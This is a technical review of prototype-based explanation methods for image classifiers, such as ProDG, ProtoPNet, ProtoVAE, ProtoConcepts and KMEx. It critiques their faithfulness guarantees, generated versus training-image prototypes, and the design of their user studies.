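ProDG works with classifiers that have a feature extractor Φ followed by standard final steps. Φ turns the image into a grid of vectors, and the numbers in each vector are its channels (ResNet-50 has 2,048). The classifier averages the vectors over the grid to get one vector v, then multiplies v by a weight matrix W to get the class scores. It stores no reference points and measures no distances. ProDG treats each channel as a prototype, so "this looks like that" means the input and the generated picture activate the same channel.

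In an ordinary classifier, one channel may respond to several unrelated things. ProDG therefore multiplies every vector in the grid by a matrix U that rotates the feature space, making each new channel a mixture of the old ones. The aim is for each mixture to respond to a single visual feature. *EPIC*, an earlier method from the same group, learns its matrix from training images and displays the five images that activate each channel most.

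Both methods look for a matrix that gives high purity. To calculate the purity of image x for channel c, ProDG finds the grid position (h, w) where that channel is strongest and divides its value by the length of the whole vector there:

purity(x; U, c) = Z_c,h,w / ‖Z_h,w‖, where Z = UΦ(x)

The purity of the first channel is 4/5 = 0.8 for the vector (4, 3) and 1 for (5, 0). It is also 1 for (0.05, 0), although the activation is a hundred times weaker. Purity depends on only one position in the grid, so the rest of the picture can contain almost anything.

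### Optimizing the prompt

FLUX turns random noise into an image, guided by a text prompt. Two text encoders first convert the prompt into numbers, and the larger one produces 512 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. ProDG adjusts these numbers directly, so the final prompt doesn't have to correspond to any words.

ProDG starts by generating images from the names of the classifier's classes. It gives each channel the class name whose images have the highest purity for that channel. Two phases then alternate. In the first, the prompts stay fixed and ProDG adjusts U to increase the purity of the generated images. In the second, U stays fixed and ProDG adjusts the prompts to increase purity, with two penalties. One keeps each prompt near its original class name, and the other discourages the images for a channel from being too similar. (The printed formula for the second phase has the wrong sign on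 purity, which would reward impure images. The text makes the intention clear.)

The class names may have a lasting influence on the pictures. Borycki and colleagues ran 15,000 iterations and adjusted only U in the first 1,500. Each batch contained two images for each of eight channels. With 2,048 channels, a prompt would get about 53 updates on average, or fewer if the two phases alternated between iterations. They don't report how much the prompts changed.

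To explain a label, ProDG multiplies each channel's average activation by its weight for the predicted class and selects the channels with the largest products. It then generates pictures from these channels' prompts and draws a box around the region where each channel is strong and pure.

### What the rotation guarantees

Borycki and colleagues write that their method "mathematically guarantees absolute faithfulness to the classifier's original predictions." The guarantee holds because ProDG also changes the final weights from W to WUᵀ, which reverses the rotation:

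(WUᵀ)(Uv) = W(UᵀU)v = Wv

Suppose there are two channels and two classes, A and B. The table shows the same image before and after two clockwise rotations.

| Rotation | Channels | Weights for A | Weights for B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 11 | 10 |
| About 37° | (5, 0) | (2.2, −0.4) | (2, 1) | 11 | 10 |
| 90° | (3, −4) | (1, −2) | (2, −1) | 11 | 10 |

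Any other angle, including a random one, would give the same scores. Leaving the scores unchanged is an advantage over methods that replace the final layers. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 keeps its accuracy of 80.8% with ProDG or EPIC, but drops to 67.8% with InfoDisent, which trains a new classification head. Borycki and colleagues also report unchanged accuracy on birds and dogs. Unchanged accuracy is expected from the algebra, so these results don't test the quality of the explanations.

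The classifier doesn't use the pictures to calculate its scores. If ProDG displayed an unrelated picture for every channel, the scores would still be 11 and 10. The guarantee covers only the rewritten classifier, so it doesn't ensure that a picture shows what activates its channel.

Even with the guarantee, the explanation can be incomplete, because ProDG counts negative activations as zero when it selects channels. After the 90° rotation, the first channel contributes 3 points to the score for A and the second contributes (−4) × (−2) = 8. ProDG would show only the first channel and leave out most of the score. Borycki and colleagues don't report how often this happens with the rotations that ProDG learns.

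Since every rotation preserves the predictions, the choice of U depends on purity, which ProDG measures on FLUX's images. This makes the comparison between channel and picture somewhat circular. If a channel starts with pictures of tortoises, the first phase turns it toward whatever the generated tortoises activate. A tortoise is then a good picture of the channel partly because the tortoises helped to define it, much as García-Cuesta and colleagues' encoder could learn to place 3s around a random point. Real photographs might activate the channel for a different reason. A user without data can't check this, but researchers could find the ImageNet photographs that activate each channel most and compare them with the generated pictures.

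Clear pictures are not strong evidence that the rotation has found special directions either. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that random directions in a network's feature space often seem interpretable, though less often than single channels.

### The missing purity scores

ProDG passes every generated picture back through the classifier, so purity could serve as a rough round-trip check. The decoders trained jointly with a classifier had no such feedback. But Borycki and colleagues don't report the purity of their final pictures, or how strongly the pictures activate their channels.

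The ProDG paper reports how much the pictures for one channel differ, using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance between two images. The averages were between 0.61 and 0.64, presented as evidence that the generator doesn't keep producing the same image. But two pictures with nothing in common would also have a high LPIPS distance, so variety is only useful if the pictures share the feature that activates the channel.

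Borycki and colleagues also tried removing parts of the training loss. The pictures drifted away from the intended concept without the purity term, and became less consistent in meaning without the penalty that keeps prompts near class names. As with the unrealistic cars in the 2018 experiment, the worse-looking pictures weren't necessarily less faithful. Removing the penalty lets the search concentrate more on purity, so the pictures made without it may have isolated their channels better.

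In a user study on ImageNet, participants chose between two explanations for an image. One started from the class names that the image activated most strongly, and the other from random class names. Participants chose the matching explanation 73% of the time. Borycki and colleagues compare this with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, but those figures come from a different task. In the study for *EPIC*, participants saw explanations for the classifier's two highest-scoring classes and had to work out which one it had chosen. The two top classes often look alike, whereas a random class is usually easy to rule out. If one explanation shows birds and the other trucks, participants can choose correctly without knowing what the channels respond to. Accuracy was lower on the dataset that contains only birds.

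Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the classifier's decision. ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85, ahead of InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. The paper calls the 0.10 gap between ProDG and InfoDisent significant but the 0.35 gap between ProDG and EPIC not significant. These claims can't both be right, because the significance test uses the same threshold for every pair. In any case, participants had no independent way to know what the decision depended on, so their rankings mostly measure how convincing the explanations seemed.

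### Generative prior bias

Borycki and colleagues acknowledge a limitation they call generative prior bias. If a channel responds to something entirely outside what the generator has learned, the search may not find a valid picture. They recommend switching to a generator made for the domain. For hospital scans, someone has to train that generator on scans, which again requires private data.

When a search fails, a strong generator may still produce a sharp, realistic picture, which is more misleading than an obviously bad one. Feather and colleagues found that classifiers can respond to patterns that look like noise to people, whereas FLUX has learned to make pictures that look like photographs or artwork. If a channel responds to a certain fine texture, FLUX may draw an animal whose fur contains some of it, and a viewer will name the animal rather than the texture.

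Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the trade-off with a formula. To visualize a feature, they sample images with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(β·s(x))

where p(x) is the image's probability under the generator, s(x) is the activation of the feature, and β controls how much the activation counts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 for a zebra and 10 for a bare pattern of stripes, but the generator makes zebras 10 million times as often. With β = 1, a zebra is still about 25,000 times as likely to appear as the pattern. With β = 4, the pattern is about 2,600 times as likely as a zebra. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the picture alone doesn't reveal that the feature prefers bare stripes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favoring natural images can hide unnatural evidence that a model relies on.

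Zhou and colleagues also argue that optimizing prompts limits which images can be found, because some features respond to images that no prompt would produce. ProDG narrows the range further by penalizing prompts that move away from the class names. Zhou and colleagues' own method avoids prompts and adjusts the image toward higher activation at every step of generation. They compared it with an earlier prompt-based method on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, after tuning both to reach similar activations. Human raters scored how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and the prompt-based one 1.95. Matching the activations makes this a fairer comparison than ProDG's user study, but pictures can clearly share an idea that isn't what the feature responds to.

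Planting a known feature in the network would give a more direct test. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used networks with hidden triggers, planted features that make a network give a particular label. For each visualization method, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. One entry, by Tagade and Rumbelow, optimized pixels without an image generator. Running the same test on ProDG with an unnatural trigger would show whether its pictures reveal the trigger or replace it with something realistic.

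### Averages inside an image generator

FLUX's bias toward realistic images is a source of error in ProDG because the pictures are supposed to explain a classifier. When the generator is the model being explained, the pictures should reflect its bias. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, 2026) studies diffusion models themselves. These models generate an image by starting with noise and removing it over many steps. The paper looks for the average image that a diffusion model associates with a prompt such as "a photo of a dog."

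Their method starts from 1,000 samples of noise. At each early step, it averages the activations of a middle layer of the model over all the samples. It then adjusts each noisy image until its activations are close to the average, and lets the model remove some noise. By the end, the samples have converged on nearly the same image. This image is sharp because the model generates it in the usual way, whereas averaging the latent codes of finished images and decoding the result gives a blur.

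The results were much more consistent than those of two adapted methods that also produced sharp pictures. Measured with the image encoder CLIP, the average distance between prototypes generated from different starting noise was 0.031, compared with 0.168 and 0.180 for the other two methods. The prompt "freedom" consistently produced the Statue of Liberty, which may be a good picture of what this model associates with the word, if not of freedom itself. Four variants of the model all produced a Venice-like canal for "Italy," while "soldier" produced a man in two variants and a female anime-style cadet in another.

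The picture is meant to be faithful to an average inside the model. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues recalculate this average at each step from samples their method has already pulled together, not from the model's ordinary outputs. When they instead used the average activations from 1,000 undisturbed runs as targets in a control experiment, the images became increasingly corrupted. The picture their method produces is still fairly central. Its average CLIP distance from ordinary samples is 0.179, against 0.195 and 0.197 for the two sharp alternatives.

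The realistic style of the pictures is partly the researchers' choice, because in the main experiments they told the model to avoid drawings, close-ups and anything "ugly," among other things. Averaging can also hide less common meanings, as with "fan," where the average shows only an electric fan. The researchers therefore group the samples and make a separate picture for each group. This works better after fine-tuning the model on each group, but they acknowledge that fine-tuning changes the model they are trying to examine.

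### Patronus: prototypes that guide the generator

In *Patronus*, Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli (2025) built a diffusion model with its own prototypes. An encoder compares patches of a photograph with 100 learned prototypes, using the same similarity function as ProtoPNet. The 100 similarity scores then guide the diffusion model as it rebuilds the photograph from noise. The researchers trained the encoder, prototypes and diffusion model together, without class labels.

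To visualize a prototype, Patronus encodes a photograph, raises that prototype's score to a plausible maximum, and keeps the other scores fixed. It then generates a new image from the changed scores and cuts out the patch that best matches the prototype. This picture should accurately reflect how the prototype affects image generation. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) points out that amplifying a feature shows its effects rather than what activates it. In Patronus, the encoder determines what activates a prototype and the diffusion model determines its effects, so the picture could differ from what activates the prototype.

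Weng and colleagues tested this by encoding the changed images again, a check that the ProtoVAE and ProtoFlow papers don't include. Raising a prototype's score increased its measured score in the new image by about 0.35 on average, while the other scores hardly changed. The two exceptions were prototypes with little visible meaning. The scores therefore usually move in the right direction, but Weng and colleagues don't report how close the measured scores come to the values that guided the new images.

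Showing only a patch of an image can hide a prototype's other effects. In one experiment, Weng and colleagues selected photographs of faces so that people with blonde or brown hair smiled and people with black hair didn't. Raising a black-hair prototype then also removed the smile, an unwanted connection that is visible in the complete image but not in a patch of black hair.

Raising the score also shows only part of what a prototype represents. Prototype 82 looks like heavy eye make-up, and raising its score adds make-up and rosy cheeks. Lowering the score makes eyeglasses appear, which the picture of the prototype does not suggest.

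## Generated pictures compared with training images

Oscar Li, Chaofan Chen and Cynthia Rudin worked on the 2018 network, which used a decoder, and then on ProtoPNet, which dropped the decoder and made training images the usual way to show a prototype. Their reasons for the change still account for most of the argument for training images, though later experiments have shown that real photographs can mislead people too.

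### Why they dropped the decoder

Chen and colleagues wrote that the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes when the network learned from natural photographs. Removing the decoder made training easier, which in their view led to better explanations and accuracy. It also let a prototype represent part of an image, so the network could compare a bird's head with one prototype and its wing with another.

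The claim about accuracy is the least convincing. ProtoPNet also had a much larger encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, and compared parts instead of whole images. Any of these changes could have raised its accuracy. When Sandoval-Segura and Lawson removed only the decoder from AutoProtoNet, accuracy hardly changed.

Projection is a stronger argument for using training images. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype classifiers, describes ProtoPNet's training as a cycle of three steps. First the encoder and the prototypes learn together, then projection moves each prototype onto the encoding of its nearest training patch, and finally only the class weights change. If training ends after this step, encoding the source photograph again gives exactly the prototype, so the round-trip error is zero by construction. None of the decoders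 guarantees this.

The guarantee fails if the encoder changes after the last projection. A 2023 comparison by Gautam and colleagues suggests that this may happen in practice, as 61% of ProtoPNet's prototypes for MNIST were not the most similar prototype for any training image. That should be nearly impossible after an exact projection, because each prototype has a source image at distance zero. It could happen if several prototypes were projected onto the same image and only one of them counted as the closest, which is plausible because the prototypes for 1, 4, 5 and 7 looked very alike. But the encoder may also have kept changing after the projection, since the listed settings were 15 epochs of training with a projection every 10.

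Projection also changes the classifier. If it moves a prototype by δ, the distance from any image patch to that prototype changes by at most δ, but the similarity can still change a lot for patches near the prototype. For example, if a patch is 0.1 from a prototype and projection moves the prototype by 0.05, the new distance is between 0.05 and 0.15. ProtoPNet's similarity, which was 4.6, can then be anywhere from 3.8 to 6.0 (ignoring the small constant ε). Adjusting the class weights afterwards can recover some of the lost accuracy. The classifier is then slightly different, but users see its prototypes exactly, which seems better than keeping the original classifier and showing its prototypes inexactly.

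The zero error applies to the whole source photograph, but ProtoPNet shows the user only a box cut out of it. Carmichael and colleagues point out that every cell in ProtoPNet's grid can depend on the entire image, so it is inappropriate to attribute a prototype to a few of the pixels. Encoding the box alone could give a very different result.

The box can even be in the wrong place. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2023) compared ProtoPNet's boxes with heatmaps that trace a prototype's similarity backward through the network. For one prototype of a red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, the box showed the back of the head and the heatmap highlighted the beak. The heatmaps tended to pick out nearby edges, so they may be wrong too. Testing the prototype with only the beak visible, then with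 only the back of the head visible, would help show which part it responds to.

### What a photograph leaves open

An ordinary encoder can send many images to the same point, and this is Carmichael and colleagues' main objection to projection. The training image matches the prototype exactly, but another image that looks quite different might match it too, and the viewer can't tell which features the two would share.

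Schneider and Vlachos imagine a clothing classifier with one prototype that shows a red T-shirt and another that shows a black pullover. When it labels a red pullover, both prototypes may contribute, presumably the T-shirt through its color and the pullover through its shape. Even an accurate photograph of the T-shirt doesn't show that its color is what mattered. In tests on ProtoPNet, Nauta and colleagues found real cases of this kind, such as the patch of webbed feet that mostly stood for a color.

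Larger patches make the problem worse. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce ProtoPNet prototypes for neighborhoods with low and high house prices. Each box covers so many things that it's unclear which affects the predicted price. They warn of confirmation bias, since people can easily pick out whichever feature they expected to matter.

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that ProtoPNet's similarity scores can differ greatly from human judgments of similarity. They took bird photographs in which a head prototype correctly matched the head, then changed some of the pixels by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People could not see the changes, but the prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score. The network still labeled the birds correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the mismatch.

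Neural networks in general are known to be vulnerable to crafted noise, and few users will encounter it by accident. A second, more worrying experiment trained ProtoPNet on a mixture in which the images of 100 of the 200 bird species were compressed as low-quality JPEG files. Test images from those species matched the prototypes well when they were compressed too, but the similarities fell sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The network had evidently learned to recognize the traces of compression. A hospital that collects scans from several machines could run into the same problem.

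In the second experiment, the prototype's picture is a real patch that contains the traces, but a viewer sees only a bird. A decoder probably wouldn't have made the traces visible either, because it would tend to smooth them away. However, encoding the smoothed picture might have given a point far from the prototype, which would have been a warning. A projected patch gives no such warning, because its round-trip error is zero.

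Projection is also awkward when the prototype is a distribution. Carmichael and colleagues mention MGProto, whose prototypes are Gaussians like ProtoFlow's. MGProto displays each prototype by projecting its mean onto a training patch, which doesn't show the Gaussian's width.

The last objection to using training images is that somebody has to keep them and be allowed to show them. Borycki and colleagues designed ProDG for cases where that is impossible. They also argue that generated pictures are cleaner than cropped patches, which often include irrelevant background. Generated pictures aren't automatically private, though, since some of the decoded prototypes that Schneider and Vlachos inspected seemed to copy the peculiarities of individual training images.

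### Showing several patches

In *This Looks Like Those*, Chen and Rudin, with Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), returned to the problem that a single patch often leaves people unsure whether the network is comparing color or shape. Their method, ProtoConcepts, shows several training patches for each prototype rather than going back to a decoder.

To make this accurate, they turned the prototype from a point into a ball with a center c and a size r. Let d be the distance from a patch's encoding to c. The similarity is

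sim = min { log [(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], log [(r + 1) / (r + ε)] }

The second term caps the score whenever d² is at most r. For a ball with r = 4.5, patches at squared distances of 1 and 4 both get the maximum score of 0.20, while one at 9 gets 0.11. The classifier scores all patches inside the ball as equally good matches to the prototype. Each is therefore an equally faithful picture of it, and projection is unnecessary.

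Training has to produce balls that are neither empty nor too broad. One loss shrinks the balls, and another pulls several prototypes of the correct class toward each training image, whereas ProtoPNet pulls only the nearest one. After training, the method disables any prototype whose ball contains no training patch. In one bird classifier with 202 prototypes, starting with r = 4 left only about 61, and accuracy dropped from 85.4% to 81.5%. Starting with r = 4.5 left about 188 and did not reduce accuracy. With r = 5, every ball contained patches, but Ma and colleagues caution that patches in a very large ball may have little in common. With suitable settings, accuracy was close to that of the unmodified networks. ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 encoder, for example, reached 77.9% with balls and 78.0% with points.

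The extra patches can help a viewer identify the feature a prototype represents, as in their hummingbird example. An ordinary ProtoPNet explained its label for a male ruby-throated hummingbird with a patch that contained a red throat, the feature a birdwatcher would look for. The comparable prototype in the new network had several patches, some of which showed gray throats. What the patches shared seemed to be the gray head and the way it met the white breast. Someone who had seen only one of them could easily have named the throat instead.

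Ma and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants saw ten bird photographs, each with explanations for the network's two highest-scoring species, and had to work out which species the network had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time with several patches and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's single patches, a statistically significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. The improvement doesn't show that people identified the right features, because they may have done better just from seeing more pictures of each species. And if every patch in a ball shares both a color and a shape, more patches won't show whether the color or the shape matters. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of a prototype still depends on how the user's visual system interprets it.

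### KMEx: prototypes for a trained network

KMEx comes from the group that developed ProtoVAE, but it has no decoder. It keeps the encoder of an ordinary trained classifier and discards the final layer. For each class, it encodes the training images and groups them into clusters with k-means, using the average of each cluster as a prototype. It then gives each new image the class of the nearest prototype.

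Changing the final layer this way lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on seven datasets. The table compares the result with ProtoVAE. KMEx had no unused prototypes, meaning that each prototype was the most similar one for at least one training image. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | KMEx accuracy | Lead over ProtoVAE (points) | Unused prototypes, ProtoVAE | Training time, KMEx | Training time, ProtoVAE |
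|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 0.0 | 0% | 6 min | 84 min |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3% | −0.4 | 1% | 6 min | 45 min |
| SVHN | 92.4% | −1.4 | 1% | 6 min | 101 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | +2.3 | 0% | 10 min | 105 min |
| STL-10 | 91.9% | +6.3 | 64% | 3 min | 13 min |
| QuickDraw | 86.6% | +1.5 | 56% | 11 min | 95 min |
| CelebA | 98.3% | −0.3 | 34% | 66 min | 748 min |

Neither KMEx nor ProtoVAE is consistently more accurate. KMEx is much faster, but the difference in time isn't due only to the methods, because ProtoVAE trained for twice as many epochs and had a smaller encoder on the first four datasets. The gap is larger for someone who already has a trained classifier, because KMEx then needs only the clustering step.

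Gautam and colleagues display each KMEx prototype as the training image closest to it but, unlike ProtoPNet, do not move the prototype. They argue that k-means is unlikely to place a prototype outside the data. That is reasonable, but an average can still be some distance from every member of its cluster. If three images sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, their average is about 1.15 from each. Displaying any one of the three would leave out whatever distinguishes the other two.

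Gautam and colleagues don't report these distances, which would be easy to calculate. It would also be easy to project each average onto its nearest encoding and measure the drop in accuracy. If the drop were small, KMEx would have exact pictures as well as fast training. Gautam and colleagues also mention k-medoids, a clustering method whose centers are real examples, so it would give exact pictures without a separate projection, but they report no results for it.

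The same paper also shows ProtoVAE's STL-10 prototypes as their nearest training images, to make the comparison with KMEx fair. This makes the variety of the prototypes easier to compare, but it hides whether a prototype lies in a region with little or no data, because even a prototype there has a nearest training image, which looks as good as any other. Almost two thirds of the prototypes were unused, which suggests that many lay in such regions. A decoder might have produced something odd for them, as ProtoVAE's did for the male face prototype that turned up among the women.

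### Can people read training patches?

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also asked 15 people to judge prototypes made from real patches. The study used ten ImageNet classes that need no expert knowledge, including ambulances, dragonflies and toasters. Half of the comparison used ProtoPNet and half used ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks for one prototype after another and doesn't assign its prototypes to classes.

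Given the prototypes for a class, people picked the right class out of ten 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. When they then saw each prototype with its class, they unanimously judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's to be useful for recognizing the class.

A few random patches from photographs of ambulances would probably be enough to tell ambulances from toasters, and the study had no such control, so the 98% is less impressive than it looks. ProtoTree's lower score doesn't mean that its pictures were less faithful, because its first few prototypes serve to split up the whole dataset and so often come from unrelated classes.

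The low ratings for usefulness had several causes. Some of the snowmobile prototypes showed only background, and three of the ten showed skis. The match between patch and input could also be puzzling. For example, one ski prototype matched wheels, tracks and whole snowmobiles in other photographs.

Tests with artificial images are easier to interpret because the researchers knew what defined each class. In one set, every class was a combination of three shapes, such as a cube, a sphere and a cone. ProtoPNet classified the images accurately, but all the prototypes for one class showed background. The network may have chosen that class whenever the others matched badly, or the background cells may have carried information about shapes elsewhere in the image. In a simpler set, each class had two shapes that no other class had, and both prototypes for a class showed the same shape. These repetitive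 pictures don't fully describe the class, but they may well be faithful to how the network classifies, since one shape is enough to identify the class.

### The designs side by side

The table puts the main designs together. Its last column shows whether anyone has tested the prototypes for class agreement or by editing images.

| Design | Source of the picture | Round-trip error | What ties appearance to class | Largest images | Checks on the prototypes |
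|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 network | Decoder | Unmeasured | Learned weights only | 64 × 64 | Class agreement, on digits |
| García-Cuesta and colleagues | Decoder | Unmeasured | Learned weights only | 28 × 28 | Class agreement |
| AutoProtoNet | Decoder | Unmeasured | Each prototype averages examples of its class | 84 × 84 | None |
| ProtoVAE | VAE decoder | Unmeasured | Loss pulls images toward their class's prototypes, but the weights are free | 224 × 224 | None |
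| ProtINN | Nearest neighbor, as the inverse gave noise | Unmeasured | Learned weights, which the user can see | ImageNet photographs | None |
| ProtoFlow | Inverse network | Unmeasured, rarely exactly zero | Fixed class for each prototype | 64 × 64 | None |
| ProDG | Text-to-image generator | No distance to measure; final purity unreported | Weights of the original classifier | ImageNet photographs | None |
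| ProtoPNet | Training patch, after projection | Zero for the whole source photograph | Projection within the class, and weights that favor it | 224 × 224 | Editing, by Nauta and colleagues |
| ProtoConcepts | All training patches in a ball | Zero, if any point in the ball counts as a match | Same as in the network it modifies | Same as ProtoPNet | None |
| KMEx | Nearest training image | Unmeasured | Clustering within the class, and the nearest prototype decides | 224 × 224 | None |

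(ProtoVAE's 224 pixels are for the face photographs in the KMEx paper, which shows its prototypes as training images.)

In all ten designs, even ProtoPNet, the classifier can label an image without using the prototype's picture. A user therefore needs separate evidence that the picture belongs to the prototype. Projection is the only step in the table that provides this evidence for a prototype that is a single point, and ProtoConcepts provides it for a prototype that is a region. Among the designs that generate pictures, Patronus comes closest to providing it, because the changed images were encoded again, but Patronus has no classes, so it is not in the table.

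A prototype can look like one class and count toward another, whether its picture is generated or is a training image. AutoProtoNet and ProtoFlow generate their pictures and fix each prototype's class in advance, while ProtINN shows neighboring training images and leaves the weights between prototypes and classes free. The known mismatches, such as a prototype that looked like a 2 but functioned as a 7, came from networks with free weights.

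Training patches are popular as prototypes largely because of image size. Retrieving a patch is no harder at 224 pixels than at 28, whereas a decoder or an inverse network has to learn to generate every pixel. ProDG avoids this by using an existing generator, but its images then reflect that generator's biases.

The most thorough editing test was run on ProtoPNet and found misleading patches, even though ProtoPNet's pictures match its prototypes exactly. Designs with inexact pictures presumably have at least as many, but the number is unknown because nobody has run the test on them.

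### Two pictures of the same prototype

Comparing designs can't show whether generated pictures explain a classifier better than training images, because the designs differ in too many other ways. For example, the ProDG user study compared generated pictures with real ones from EPIC and InfoDisent, using three photographs from ImageNet and three of birds. But each method had found its own prototypes, and ProDG showed complete images while the other two showed small crops. A participant who preferred ProDG may have liked its prototypes, its larger pictures or the fact that the pictures were generated.

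ProtoVAE would allow a fairer test, since each of its prototypes has both a decoded picture g(p) and a nearest training image x. The first step needs no participants. It is to encode both pictures and compare their distances from the prototype:

‖f(g(p)) − p‖ and ‖f(x) − p‖

Both distances are measured in the same latent space, so they can be compared directly. If the training image is closer to the prototype in most cases, there is little reason to use decoded pictures to show single points in that space. If the decoded pictures are closer, they show something about the prototypes that the retrieved training images don't.

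The second step would be to show one group of people the decoded pictures and another group the training images. Both groups would see pairs of new photographs and guess which one the classifier places closer to the prototype. This is a better question than which explanation people prefer, because it has a right answer. Some pairs should show the same class, such as two white dogs on different backgrounds, so that people can't answer just by recognizing a dog. A third group could see both the decoded pictures and the training images. If a decoded picture is blurry where the training image shows a collar, they might guess correctly that the collar doesn't matter to the classifier, or they might be misled by a blur that came only from averaging.
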